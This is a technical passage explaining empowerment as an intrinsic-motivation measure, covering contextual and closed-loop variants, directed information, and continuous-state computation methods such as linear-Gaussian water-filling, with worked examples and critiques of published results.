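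Contextual empowerment covers the cases in between. A context K is whatever the agent knows about the world before it acts. For each value k, the agent's channel is p(s|a, k) = Σ p(r|k) p(s|a, r), with capacity 𝔈(k). Contextual empowerment is the average of these capacities, 𝔈(K) = Σ p(k) 𝔈(k). For example, a sign on the door might name the kind of room but be wrong one time in ten. After reading "ordinary", the agent gets light with probability 0.9 if it presses left and 0.1 if it presses right. These are the same probabilities as for the slipping agent, so contextual empowerment is 0.531 bits.

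In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues accept any variables as a context as long as the agent's upcoming actions can't affect them. The most informative context is the full state of the world. If the agent can't observe that, the next best is the complete history of its own actions and sensor readings, because it can't know more about the present state than it can infer from that history.

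They also write that state-specific empowerment is never smaller than the context-free value, which is true of the average but not of every state. Suppose the buttons work normally in half of all rooms and are disconnected in the other half, where the light stays off. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart has an empowerment of 0.322 bits. If it can, it has 1 bit in a working room and 0 in a disconnected one, an average of 0.5. Learning that it is in a disconnected room therefore lowers its empowerment from 0.322 bits to 0.

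All of these values assume that the agent's probabilities, even if vague, are correct. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with a poor model of the world computes only an approximation of its empowerment. An agent that mistakes a disconnected room for a working one would overestimate its empowerment by one bit.

### Why knowledge can't lower the average

Salge and colleagues give the general ordering

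𝔈(free) ≤ 𝔈(K) ≤ 𝔈(R)

and credit the proof to Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a doctoral thesis from the same group. It rests on Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Capacity is a convex function of the channel, so averaging several tables can't produce a capacity above the average of their capacities.

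This takes a few lines to show. Let the agent draw its actions from a distribution that achieves capacity for the averaged channel, and let it use this distribution in every context. A and K are then independent, so I(A;K) = 0 and

𝔈(free) = I(A;S) ≤ I(A;S, K) = I(A;K) + I(A;S|K) = I(A;S|K).

The last term averages, over contexts, the information that this one distribution achieves. In each context, that information is at most the maximum, 𝔈(k), so averaging gives 𝔈(free) ≤ 𝔈(K).

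Applying the same argument within a single context k, with the states r in place of the contexts, gives 𝔈(k) ≤ Σ p(r|k) 𝔈(r). Averaging over k gives 𝔈(K) ≤ 𝔈(R). This step assumes that the context gives the agent information about the state but does not itself affect the sensor.

The two inequalities in the proof correspond to two benefits of knowledge that Capdepuy distinguishes. An agent that knows the context can better tell which action produced a given reading, and can also choose its actions to suit the context. In the two-button example, the whole gain comes from telling the actions apart, because pressing each button half the time is the best choice in both kinds of room.

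With three buttons, knowing which is which helps the agent both when it looks at the light and when it chooses what to press. Suppose that one button turns the light on, the other two turn it off, and each is equally likely to be the "on" button. Without any knowledge, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. If it learns which button is which only when it looks at the light, its best choice is to press all three equally often, which gives H(1/3), or 0.918 bits. If it knows before it presses, it can choose the "on" button half the time, which gives 1 bit.

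### The smallest context that loses nothing

An agent rarely needs to know everything about its state. The state of a room might include its number, the colour of its walls and the weather outside, but the agent needs only one bit, ordinary or swapped, to use the buttons. Salge and colleagues define a minimal optimal context as one with the lowest entropy H(K) among all contexts K for which 𝔈(K) = 𝔈(R). More than one context may qualify.

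How much the agent needs to know also depends on its sensor. Suppose swapped rooms have blue walls, ordinary rooms have white ones, and the final reading includes the wall color. Pressing left then leads to "on, white" or "off, blue", and pressing right leads to "off, white" or "on, blue". The two buttons never produce the same reading, so even the averaged channel carries 1 bit. The minimal optimal context now has an entropy of 0, so the agent doesn't need to know anything beforehand.

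Klyubin and colleagues wanted agents to use such contexts to discover distinctions that matter to them. If sorting its past experience in a certain way raises an agent's empowerment, that sorting probably reflects a feature of the world that changes what the agent's actions do.

### A robot dog and a book

They tried this on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, which lay on a desk. Its only action was to tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, and they recorded the reading at the end of each interval, when earlier movements no longer affected it. Every 200 actions, they put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. The experiment lasted 1,000 actions.

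The robot had no direct information about the book, so the researchers gave it a context automaton, a small machine with two states. Its next state depends on its current state, the latest action and the latest reading. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the automaton whose state, used as the context, gave the highest contextual empowerment. The fitness included a penalty equal to the mutual information between the automaton's state and the action. The two are independent in principle, but they can be correlated by chance in a short record.

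The researchers sorted the angles and the distances into 2 to 15 bins each and repeated the search for every combination of bin counts. The ranges below cover all combinations.

| Context | Empowerment, bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 |
| Whether the book was there | 0.61 to 2.15 |
| State of the best evolved automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 |

Whenever knowing about the book would have raised empowerment significantly, the search tended to find an automaton that raised it almost as much. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that the automaton had reconstructed the book's presence from the robot's own data, and they suggest that this gives the robot's actions a rudimentary kind of "meaning".

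The gain in bits is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the ordering above, dividing the records into two groups can't lower the estimated average, as long as the groups are independent of the actions. Even a random division would usually raise it a little, because a table estimated from fewer trials shows more accidental differences between its rows. With 15 bins each for angle and distance, the table has 225 entries, and splitting 1,000 trials by context leaves only a few for each entry. The algorithm also evolved the automata on the same data it used to score them. Stronger evidence is that the gains rose and fell with the value of knowing about the book from one combination of bins to the next. But the setting was favourable, since the book was the only outside factor the researchers varied, and it had two states, like the automaton.

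Capdepuy later replaced the evolutionary search with two iterative algorithms based on the information bottleneck, the compression technique that Anthony and colleagues used to group action sequences.

### Learning something halfway

A context is what the agent knows before its first action, but the agent may also learn something between actions. Suppose the agent makes two button presses, and the first does nothing. A coin toss then decides whether the buttons are ordinary or swapped, and a reliable sign shows the result. The second press sets the light.

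An open-loop agent chooses both presses in advance. A closed-loop agent may let its second press depend on the sign. Their empowerment depends on which readings count as the channel's output:

| Output | Open-loop, bits | Closed-loop, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final light only | 0 | 1 |
| Sign and final light | 1 | 1 |

If only the light counts as the outcome, each of the four fixed sequences leaves it on half the time, so the open-loop agent has 0 bits of empowerment. The closed-loop agent has 1 bit because it can follow the rule "press whichever button turns the light on" or the opposite rule, and each rule reliably leaves the light in a different state.

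If the sign is also part of the sensor reading, the sequence left-left leads to "ordinary, on" or "swapped, off", and left-right leads to "ordinary, off" or "swapped, on". The second press can be worked out from the two readings together, so fixed sequences already carry the full bit and reacting to the sign adds nothing.

Including the sign in the output raises the open-loop value by exactly as much as feedback did, but it doesn't give the agent the same control over the light. The closed-loop agent can make sure the light is on at the end. The open-loop agent can only choose whether the light matches the sign, so if it wanted the light on, it would succeed half the time. It sees the sign only after acting, yet its capacity is the same as if it had seen the sign beforehand.

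Comparisons between open and closed loops should therefore keep the output fixed. In a noiseless world with a known starting state, feedback doesn't change the capacity for either output, because the agent can predict every reading and each rule for reacting to readings amounts to one fixed action sequence. In the five-cell corridor, the capacity stays at 2.32 bits for the final cell and 3.17 bits for both readings even if the agent can react.

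With noise, feedback can help even if the output includes every reading. In the three-button version, with the sign showing which button turns the light on, fixed sequences reach 0.918 bits and rules reach 1 bit. The gain can be much larger if a random event might push the agent somewhere it can't return from without correcting its course.

### Directed information

Once actions depend on readings, the mutual information between the two no longer measures what the actions do. Suppose the buttons are disconnected, the light stays off, and the agent presses left if the sign shows "ordinary" and right if it shows "swapped". The presses and readings have 1 bit of mutual information, although no press affects anything. The open-loop definition avoids this problem, as it did with the umbrella, by removing the arrow from sensor to action, but a closed-loop agent needs that arrow.

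The information theorist James Massey offered a way out in 1990 with directed information. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, the idea goes back to Marko's 1973 theory of two-way communication. For each reading, it counts only the actions that came before that reading:

I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A(t), ..., A(t+i−1); S(t+i) | S(t+1), ..., S(t+i−1)), summed over i = 1, ..., n.

All these quantities are conditional on the starting state. Ordinary mutual information is the same sum, but with all n actions in every term. With the disconnected buttons, the term for the sign includes only the first press, which gives no information about the sign. The term for the light is also 0, so directed information is 0. With working buttons, the term for the light rises to 1 bit if the agent presses left and right equally often.

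The missing bit in the disconnected room flows in the opposite direction, from the sign to the second press. Under the conservation law of Massey and Massey (2005), the mutual information between actions and readings always equals the directed information from actions to readings plus the directed information from earlier readings to actions.

Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that the agent can achieve:

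𝔈(closed) = max I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ), over all policies,

where a policy gives the probabilities of each action for every possible history of earlier actions and readings. Fixed sequences are among the policies, and without feedback directed information equals mutual information. The closed-loop value is therefore never below the open-loop value for the whole series of readings, which in turn is never below the open-loop value for the final reading alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the "most generous" choice for this reason. Its upper limit is still n log₂ k bits for k actions and n steps.

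The term "closed-loop" can refer to different quantities. Ji and colleagues also let the agent react, but they measure the channel from a skill to a single final state, whereas directed information counts every sensor reading along the way. The first quantity can never exceed the second over the same fixed number of steps.

### What does feedback cost, and how much does it matter?

Feedback seems to make the calculation hopeless. An agent with five actions and 100 possible readings has 25 fixed sequences of two actions. It has 5¹⁰¹ rules, because it can pair each first action with a separate second action for every reading. Fortunately, nobody needs to list the rules. Tiomkin and Tishby, in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017), derived a recursion for the directed information from actions to states, of the kind that reinforcement learning uses to compute the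 value of a state from the values of its successors. If the agent observes the full state, closed-loop empowerment over n steps follows from

𝔈(n, s) = max [I(A;S′|s) + Σ p(s′|s) 𝔈(n−1, s′)], over all distributions p(a),

where S′ is the next state and 𝔈(0, s) is 0. In the middle of the five-cell corridor, one step gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and so does the next step from each cell the agent may have reached, for a total of 3.17 bits.

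The calculation passes over the states n times instead of going through kⁿ action sequences, so in a fully observed world closed-loop empowerment can be easier to compute at long horizons than open-loop empowerment. If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action may depend on its whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially.

Capdepuy applied directed information to empowerment in his thesis and, according to Salge and colleagues, used an example to show that feedback increases empowerment. Their 2013 survey still considered only action sequences fixed in advance. They guessed that feedback would make "little qualitative and quantitative difference for most scenarios" and would require much more computation. Feedback makes no difference in noiseless worlds with a known start, which include the grids and mazes of the early papers. They had not yet tested their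 guess in other worlds.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra soon gave a counterexample in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). In their grid world, an agent that follows a fixed action sequence from the open centre is likely to trigger a reset, and longer sequences make this more likely. Open-loop empowerment in the centre therefore falls quickly as the horizon grows, and it is highest in a corridor in the corner. With closed-loop rules, empowerment is highest in the centre. The paper says that it grows quadratically with the horizon there, but on a flat grid only the number of reachable cells can grow that fast. The paper concludes that one should not use fixed sequences even to measure empowerment, let alone to act.

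Salge and Polani, who co-wrote the survey, have since adopted a similar view. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) tests a "Windy Bridge", a grid world in which a narrow bridge over water leads to a large open area. At each step, the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water is irreversible. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because most fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that moves towards higher values stays on the near side. Their feedback version rises steadily across the bridge. Averaged over all cells, the two measures match when there is no wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind grows stronger.

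Tiomkin and colleagues do not use directed information, however. Their "process empowerment" is

max I(S(t+1), ..., S(t+n−1), A(t), ..., A(t+n−1); S(t+n)), over all policies.

Process empowerment treats the intermediate readings as inputs, along with the actions, and only the final reading as output. It therefore counts randomness that the agent didn't produce toward the agent's empowerment. If the light copied the sign regardless of what the agent pressed, process empowerment would be 1 bit, because the sign predicts the light, but directed information would be 0. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the process affects the value, and they chose this form because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

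This affects how to read the bridge experiment. In a fully observed world, process empowerment equals the entropy of the final state minus the uncertainty from the last step alone, so random gusts on earlier steps can increase it. Feedback is a natural explanation for the missing dip on the bridge, since an agent that notices a gust can step back from the edge. But the size of the gap reflects both the benefit of reacting and the increase due to the wind, and separating them would require a comparison using directed information.

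Other recent work keeps Massey's form. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* generalises it so that the actions and observations can come from different stretches of time, and takes the maximum over a given class of agents instead of all possible policies. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives both this definition and Capdepuy's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form to compare empowerment with a person's ability to reach goals, because a person sees the state of the world while acting. They treat the whole series of states as the channel's output, so their values include differences in route that process empowerment and the original definition leave out.

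## How is it defined and computed for continuous actions and states?

When actions and states are continuous, such as motor torques and joint angles, empowerment is still the capacity of the channel from action sequences to the later sensor reading, but a probability density replaces the table of probabilities. The capacity is infinite unless one assumes some noise and a limit on the actions. The choice of noise and limit affects the number of bits and sometimes which states score highest.

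### Why a perfect real-valued channel has infinite capacity

For a continuous variable, an integral over the density p(s) replaces the sum in the entropy formula:

h(S) = −∫ p(s) log₂ p(s) ds.

If a sensor reading S is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width w, its differential entropy h(S) is log₂ w, which is 0 for a width of 1 and negative for anything narrower. The value depends on the units, since switching from metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Mutual information is still h(S) − h(S|A), and it doesn't depend on the units because changing them adds the same amount to both terms.

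Suppose the agent can choose any number from 0 to 1 and the sensor reproduces it exactly, so S = A. If we divide the interval into N equal parts, the agent can pick the midpoint of any part and the sensor shows which one it picked, so the empowerment is at least log₂ N bits. N can be arbitrarily large, so the empowerment has no upper limit. In the formula, h(S) is at most 0, but h(S|A) is minus infinity because the action determines the reading exactly. As Salge and colleagues explain, a real number of unlimited precision can store any amount of information.

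Noise alone doesn't solve the problem. If the noise has a fixed size but actions can be arbitrarily large, the agent can space its actions so far apart that their outcomes are rarely confused.

With both noise and a limit on the actions, the capacity is finite. Suppose the actions range from 0 to L and the noise is uniform over an interval of width δ. The readings then lie in an interval of width L + δ, so h(S) is at most log₂(L + δ), while h(S|A) is log₂ δ. The capacity is therefore at most log₂(1 + L/δ). If L is a whole multiple of δ, the agent reaches this bound by choosing equally often among the actions 0, δ, 2δ, ..., L, whose readings fill the interval without overlapping. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1 there are 11 such actions, which gives 3.46 bits. The capacity is again the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, but now the noise determines which outcomes are distinguishable.

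Computer simulations have the same problem in a less obvious form. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, simulated a pendulum, a bicycle and a two-link gymnast whose equations contain no noise. In such a system, nearly every action sequence ends in a slightly different state. Five actions over three steps give 125 sequences, so empowerment would be log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, in nearly every state. They added a little Gaussian noise to the outcomes and interpret this noise as the limited precision of an agent's actions or sensors.

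### Sorting the values into bins

The simplest method is to sort continuous values into bins and treat each bin as a discrete action or sensor reading. Klyubin and colleagues did this with the robot dog's head angles and distances. The resulting empowerment value depends on where the bin edges lie.

Salge and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a line by 0.2 at each step, and the researcher rounds its position to the nearest whole number. Suppose its two actions are a step left and a step right. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is 0. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The line is the same everywhere, so this difference comes entirely from the rounding. Empowerment is 1 bit at the 40% of positions within 0.2 of a rounding boundary and 0 elsewhere. If the agent's own sensor reported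 only whole numbers, the difference would be real, because the agent could tell its two actions apart at 1.5 but not at 1.0.

Finer bins remove this artefact but introduce another. With bins 0.1 wide, the agent's two actions always end in different bins, so every position has an empowerment of 1 bit. If the bins are so narrow that each action sequence produces a different sensor reading, empowerment in every state is the logarithm of the number of sequences, so it gives no information about the world.

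Narrow bins can also make the estimate of empowerment too high if the probabilities are estimated from trials. Suppose an agent tries each of ten actions twice, and the actions have no effect on a sensor reading that is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 bins. Nearly all of the 20 readings fall into different bins, so each reading seems to identify the action that produced it. The estimate is close to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, although the true value is 0.

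Bins of unequal width, each holding about the same number of trials, make better use of the data. Salge and colleagues advise fitting these bins once, to the data from all states together, because separate bins for each state would make the scores incomparable. Some better estimators of mutual information use no bins, but they need a fixed joint distribution of actions and readings, and the search for the capacity keeps changing the distribution of actions.

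### Sampling the outcomes

Jung and colleagues keep the list of action sequences finite but leave the state continuous. They assume that one can write down the density p(s|aⁿ) of outcomes for each sequence, for example a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then works as before, except that the divergence D(aⁿ) becomes an integral over all possible states. They estimate it by Monte Carlo integration, which means averaging over random samples:

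D(aⁿ) ≈ (1/M) Σ log₂ [p(s_j|aⁿ) / q(s_j)], summed over M samples s_1, ..., s_M from p(s|aⁿ).

Here q is again the average over all sequences, now of densities. The method takes four steps:

1. Use a model of the world to find the mean and variance of the outcome of each action sequence.
2. Draw M sample outcomes for each sequence.
3. Compute how probable each sample is under every sequence, including those that didn't produce it.
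4. Run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with these numbers until the estimate hardly changes.

The third step replaces the bins. A sample that is nearly as probable under a different sequence tells the agent little about what it did, so the overlap between the densities measures how hard the sequences are to tell apart. For two actions whose outcomes are Gaussian with the same variance, empowerment depends only on the distance between the two means:

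| Distance between the means, in standard deviations of the noise | Empowerment, bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.99 |

An agent that steps 0.2 left or right ends at one of two points 0.4 apart. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, its empowerment is 0.91 bits at every point on the line, and the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 disappears.

The method is slow because it compares every action sequence with every other. With m sequences and M samples per sequence, each round takes on the order of m² × M operations. Jung and colleagues used 200 samples per sequence, so for the pendulum, which had 125 sequences, they had to calculate about 3.1 million densities for each state. Adding one more action to each sequence would have multiplied this by 25. To look further ahead, they held each action constant for several simulation steps. The gymnast had three actions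 and a horizon of five, with each action lasting four simulation steps, which gives 243 sequences. Choosing a new action at each of the 20 simulation steps would have given 3.5 billion. Salge and colleagues note that Jung and colleagues had to compute everything offline, which rules the method out for controlling a robot in real time.

Sampling also adds random error to the scores. In one test, a simulated bicycle recovered from a roll to one side but fell after the same roll to the other side. With more samples, it recovered from both.

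If the agent doesn't know the dynamics, it can learn them from observed transitions. Jung and colleagues used Gaussian-process regression, which predicts a mean and a variance for each outcome. To look several steps ahead, they fed the predicted mean of one step into the next and ignored its uncertainty. This understates the variance, which tends to make outcomes look more distinct than they are. They consider the error negligible for the three to five steps they used.

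Jung and colleagues found suitable settings for the noise, the horizon and the length of a step by trial and error, and write that they had no full analytical understanding of how these interact. They used a noise variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the gymnast and 0.001 for the bicycle, with the same value for angles and angular velocities, although these have different units. If the noise is too small, the outcomes don't overlap and every state's empowerment is close to the maximum. If it is too large, the outcomes become indistinguishable.

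### The linear-Gaussian method

Making the actions continuous as well allows a much faster calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, approximate the relationship between actions and future sensor states as a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Communication engineers already knew how to compute the capacity of such a channel.

**Linearising.** Stack all the actions of a sequence into one vector a, and let f(a) be the sensor reading that follows in the absence of noise. For small actions,

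f(a) ≈ f(0) + Ta,

where T is the matrix of derivatives of each sensor variable with respect to each action. The constant f(0) shifts all readings equally and so has no effect on the information. With Gaussian noise Z, the channel is

S = TA + Z.

For example, a cart has a position and a velocity, and the agent can push it once per time step. The push changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the position one step later. For a horizon of two, T is as follows:

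| | Per unit of push 1 | Per unit of push 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in final position | 1 | 0 |
| Change in final velocity | 1 | 1 |

The second push comes too late to affect the position. One can derive T from the equations of motion, as here, or estimate it by fitting a linear regression to recorded trials, as the 2012 paper also shows.

The power limit P caps the average of |A|², the sum of the squares of all the actions in the sequence. Without this cap, the capacity would be infinite whenever the actions have any effect on the sensor.

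The noise may be larger in some sensor variables than in others, or correlated between them. Its covariance matrix K can be written as UΛUᵀ, where U is a rotation and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the noise variance along each rotated axis. Multiplying both sides of the channel equation by Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ whitens the noise, making it independent with variance 1 in every direction, and T becomes Λ^(−1/2)UᵀT. This doesn't change the mutual information, because the multiplication can be undone. It requires every variance to be above 0. If the agent could move the sensor in a direction without noise, the capacity would again be infinite.

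**Separating the channels.** Singular value decomposition writes the new T as UΣVᵀ, with a new U. Here U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, ... on its diagonal, the singular values. Rotating the actions doesn't change their total power, and rotating the sensor variables leaves the noise independent and of variance 1. In the rotated coordinates the channel therefore splits into separate channels,

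Sᵢ = σᵢAᵢ + Zᵢ,

that don't interfere with each other. The cart has two, with singular values of 1.618 and 0.618. The stronger one consists of two pushes in the same direction, the first larger than the second, and the weaker one of two pushes in opposite directions.

**The capacity of each channel.** A Gaussian variable of variance v has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πev), the highest of any variable with that variance. The agent therefore does best with Gaussian actions. If channel i gets power Pᵢ, the variance of its reading is σᵢ²Pᵢ + 1, of which 1 is noise. Subtracting the entropy of the noise and adding up the channels gives

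𝔈 = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), over all ways of dividing P among the channels.

The singular value is squared because doubling a channel's gain doubles the size of the signal and quadruples its variance. Salge and colleagues' 2013 survey has σ instead of σ² in both the formula and the discussion of the power limit.

Water-filling divides the total power P among the channels. Channel i gets Pᵢ = w − 1/σᵢ², or nothing if that is negative, with w chosen so that the powers add up to P. This is like pouring water into a tank whose floor has height 1/σᵢ² under channel i. The water fills the deepest part first, where a little more power adds the most capacity, and spreads to the next channel once it reaches the height of that channel's floor.

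Take two channels with squared gains of 4 and 1 and a power limit of 1.25. The floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger channel and raise its level to 1. From then on both channels are equally good, so the remaining 0.5 splits evenly. The stronger channel ends up with a power of 1 and the weaker one with 0.25:

½ log₂(1 + 4 × 1) + ½ log₂(1 + 1 × 0.25) = 1.16 + 0.16 = 1.32 bits.

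Putting all the power into the stronger channel would give 1.29 bits, and splitting it evenly would give 1.25. The survey's formula, taken literally, would give a maximum of 0.96.

The calculation takes one singular value decomposition per state. The matrix T has one row for each sensor variable and one column for each action in the sequence, so its size grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the number of action sequences grows exponentially. For a sequence of ten torques on a pendulum, T is a 2-by-10 matrix.

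### How good is a linear approximation?

The approximation is accurate only if T describes the effects of all the actions the agent is likely to take. It gets worse with a larger power limit, which spreads the actions more widely, and with a longer horizon, which gives small deviations more time to grow. Salge and colleagues do not derive a bound on the error.

The method also has trouble with options that appear suddenly, such as the pushable box in the grid world, which raised empowerment as soon as it came within reach. If the agent is a short distance from a box, a tiny movement doesn't touch it, so the derivative of the box's position with respect to the actions is 0. A matrix of derivatives taken at that point leaves out the box, although a larger movement could push it. Fitting T to trials with larger movements would include some of the effect, but only as an average over trials that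 reach the box and trials that don't.

Recent work takes the derivatives along the passive trajectory, which is the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) derives this version by treating the actions as small disturbances of that path. It also lets the channel's output be a whole series of states instead of only the final one. The result is still a linear Gaussian channel, though with many more dimensions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use the method for the final state. They add noise only to the observation, and a matrix C picks out the parts of the state that the agent senses, so that CT takes the place of T. Their formula for one agent is

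𝔈 ≈ max ½ log₂ (|CTΣ_A TᵀCᵀ + K| / |K|), over all covariance matrices Σ_A of the actions with a trace of at most P,

where the vertical bars are determinants and the trace is the sum of the variances of the individual actions. Water-filling finds the maximum here too, because diagonalising the matrices gives the sum over separate channels.

The passive trajectory suits systems that keep moving without any action, such as a falling pendulum. T then includes how the system's own motion magnifies or damps a push before the final state. But the approximation describes only futures close to the one where the agent does nothing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) points out that water-filling optimises the spread of the actions and keeps their mean at zero, and proposes a method that varies the mean as well. Changing the mean makes no difference in a linear system,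 because a constant push shifts all outcomes equally, but in a nonlinear system it may bring the agent to a place where further pushes have more effect.

Another approach is to look for coordinates in which the world is closer to linear. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) learns coordinates from images in which the final state depends linearly on the action sequence but can depend nonlinearly on the starting state. Neural networks can also serve as the whole model. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt used them to compute the mean and variance of the next state, so that an exact formula for the divergence between Gaussians could replace sampling.

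### The power limit can reverse the ranking of states

Increasing P raises empowerment wherever the agent has any, but it can also change which states have the most. For example, if the agent has one strong channel in state X, with singular values 3 and 0, and two weaker ones in state Y, with singular values 2 and 2, then X has higher empowerment when P is small and Y has higher empowerment when P is large.

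| Power limit P | Empowerment in X, bits | Empowerment in Y, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 3.46 |

In X all the power goes into one channel, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 9P). In Y each channel gets half the power, for a total of log₂(1 + 2P). The two are equal when 1 + 9P = (1 + 2P)², that is, at P = 1.25. An agent that seeks high empowerment prefers X below that power and Y above it.

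At low power, empowerment depends only on the largest singular value, because water-filling allocates all the power to the strongest channel. At high power, each doubling of P adds about half a bit per channel, so the state with more channels eventually has higher empowerment, however weak those channels are.

Salge and colleagues found such an inversion in the pendulum. With time steps of 0.7, raising the power limit produced a new ridge of high empowerment around the lower rest position, and in some of these cases the agent left the pendulum hanging there. They suggest that an agent with weak actuators must seek positions where small pushes have large effects, whereas a strong one can stay where it is and use force.

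That interpretation is sensible if P reflects the real strength of a motor, and we can then learn something about the body from a reversal. But Salge and colleagues also say that they limited the average square of the actions because this makes the problem tractable. A researcher who picks P for convenience is also picking which state has the higher empowerment.

### What the noise contributes

So far the noise has had a variance of 1. If its variance is v in every direction, the capacity of a channel is ½ log₂(1 + σ²P/v). Halving the amplitude of the noise divides v by four and therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the power limit. How much this adds depends on the ratio of signal to noise, σ²P/v:

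| Signal-to-noise ratio before halving the noise | Bits added per channel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The gain is nearly one bit for a strongly driven channel and nearly six bits for six such channels. It can come entirely from a change in the researcher's assumption about precision, with no change in the agent or its world. A figure such as "8 bits of empowerment" means little without the noise level and the power limit.

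Comparisons between states are less arbitrary, but changing the noise can reverse them too. In the example above, at P = 0.5, X has an empowerment of 1.23 bits and Y has 1.00. With noise of half the amplitude, X has 2.12 bits and Y has 2.32.

*C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to make learning agents safer, reaches a different conclusion about agents in deterministic worlds. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε to the next state and writes the capacity as the largest differential entropy of the noiseless next state, minus log₂(ε√(2πe)). Because the second term is the same in every state, *C-STEP* concludes that the noise doesn't affect which states score highest, and it defines a deterministic agent's empowerment as the first term alone.

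However, the first term should be the entropy of the outcome including the noise, which depends on ε. The two agree only as the noise vanishes. For example, suppose the agent can reach just two points, 10 units apart, in one state, and any point on a stretch 2 units long in another. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, empowerment is almost exactly 1 bit in the first state and at most half a bit in the second. If the standard deviation is 0.01, empowerment is still 1 bit in the first state but more than 5.5 bits in the second. The simplified definition ranks the second state higher regardless of the noise level.

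Empowerment also depends on where the noise enters. In a system with a single variable x, suppose each step multiplies x by g and then adds the agent's action. Without any action, x shrinks toward zero if g is below 1 and grows away from zero if g is above 1. After three steps, the squared gain from the actions to x is g⁴ + g² + 1. The table compares noise of variance 1 on the final reading with noise of variance 1 on each action, for P = 1.

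| g | Squared gain | Empowerment, noise on the reading | Empowerment, noise on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.60 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1.5 | 8.31 | 1.61 bits | 0.50 bits |

With noise on the sensor reading, the unstable system has the highest empowerment, because it amplifies the agent's early actions while the noise stays the same. With noise on the actions, the system amplifies the noise exactly as much as the actions, so g makes no difference. Jung et al. and Shah et al. add noise to the outcome, so the high empowerment of unstable states in their maps depends partly on that choice. Wind that buffets a real robot throughout its movement would reduce the advantage of unstable states.

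### Hard limits, energy budgets and fixed resolution

Real actuators rarely have a limit on their average squared output. Salge and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can accelerate at −4 to +10 m/s². A Gaussian distribution of actions extends beyond any such range because it gives some probability to every value. The power limit also lets an agent use all its allowed power in one large push at the best moment, whereas a motor with a hard limit can't save unused torque for later.

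A hard upper and lower limit for each action would describe such machines better. Salge and colleagues knew of no method that computes the capacity directly under such limits when there are several inputs and outputs and the noise is correlated, but one can still bound it. Suppose that the arm's sensor reports its acceleration with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 m/s². No action is more than 7 m/s² from the middle of the range, so the average squared distance from the middle is at most 49, and the Gaussian formula gives an upper bound of ½ log₂ 50, or 2.82 bits. Choosing all accelerations in the range equally often gives at least 1.76 bits, so the capacity is between 1.76 and 2.82 bits. The method of Jung and colleagues handles hard limits because the researcher lists the allowed actions, but it covers only those actions and is slower.

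Another option is to replace the power limit with a limit on the expected energy cost of an action sequence, which can include sensing and computing as well as movement. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) do this in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* to compare machines by the empowerment they get per joule. If the cost of an action is its square, the energy limit is the same as the power limit. They recommend reporting empowerment as a curve over a range of energy budgets instead of a single number. For states X and Y, the two curves would cross at 1.25, which a score at one power limit would not show.

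Takahashi and Hayashi also propose a noise convention, which is to either read the sensor at a fixed resolution or state an explicit noise model, then report this choice and use it for all the systems compared. This makes the numbers finite and comparable, although they still depend on the chosen resolution. A smooth noise model is better for mapping the states of a single world, because cutting the readings into steps brings back the artefact that gave the agent at 1.5 one bit more than the agent at 1.0.

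## What does an agent do when it maximises its own empowerment?

Empowerment gives each state a score, and researchers usually add a greedy rule to turn these scores into actions. The agent looks one action ahead and heads for the state with the highest empowerment. In simulations, agents that follow this rule have swung a pendulum upright, kept a bicycle from falling over and rebuilt the landscape around them, although nobody had set them these tasks.

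### Greedy control

At every time step, the agent goes through the same four steps:

1. For each available action a, use a model of the world to find the probability p(s′|a) of each possible next state s′.
2. Compute the n-step empowerment 𝔈(s′) of each of these states.
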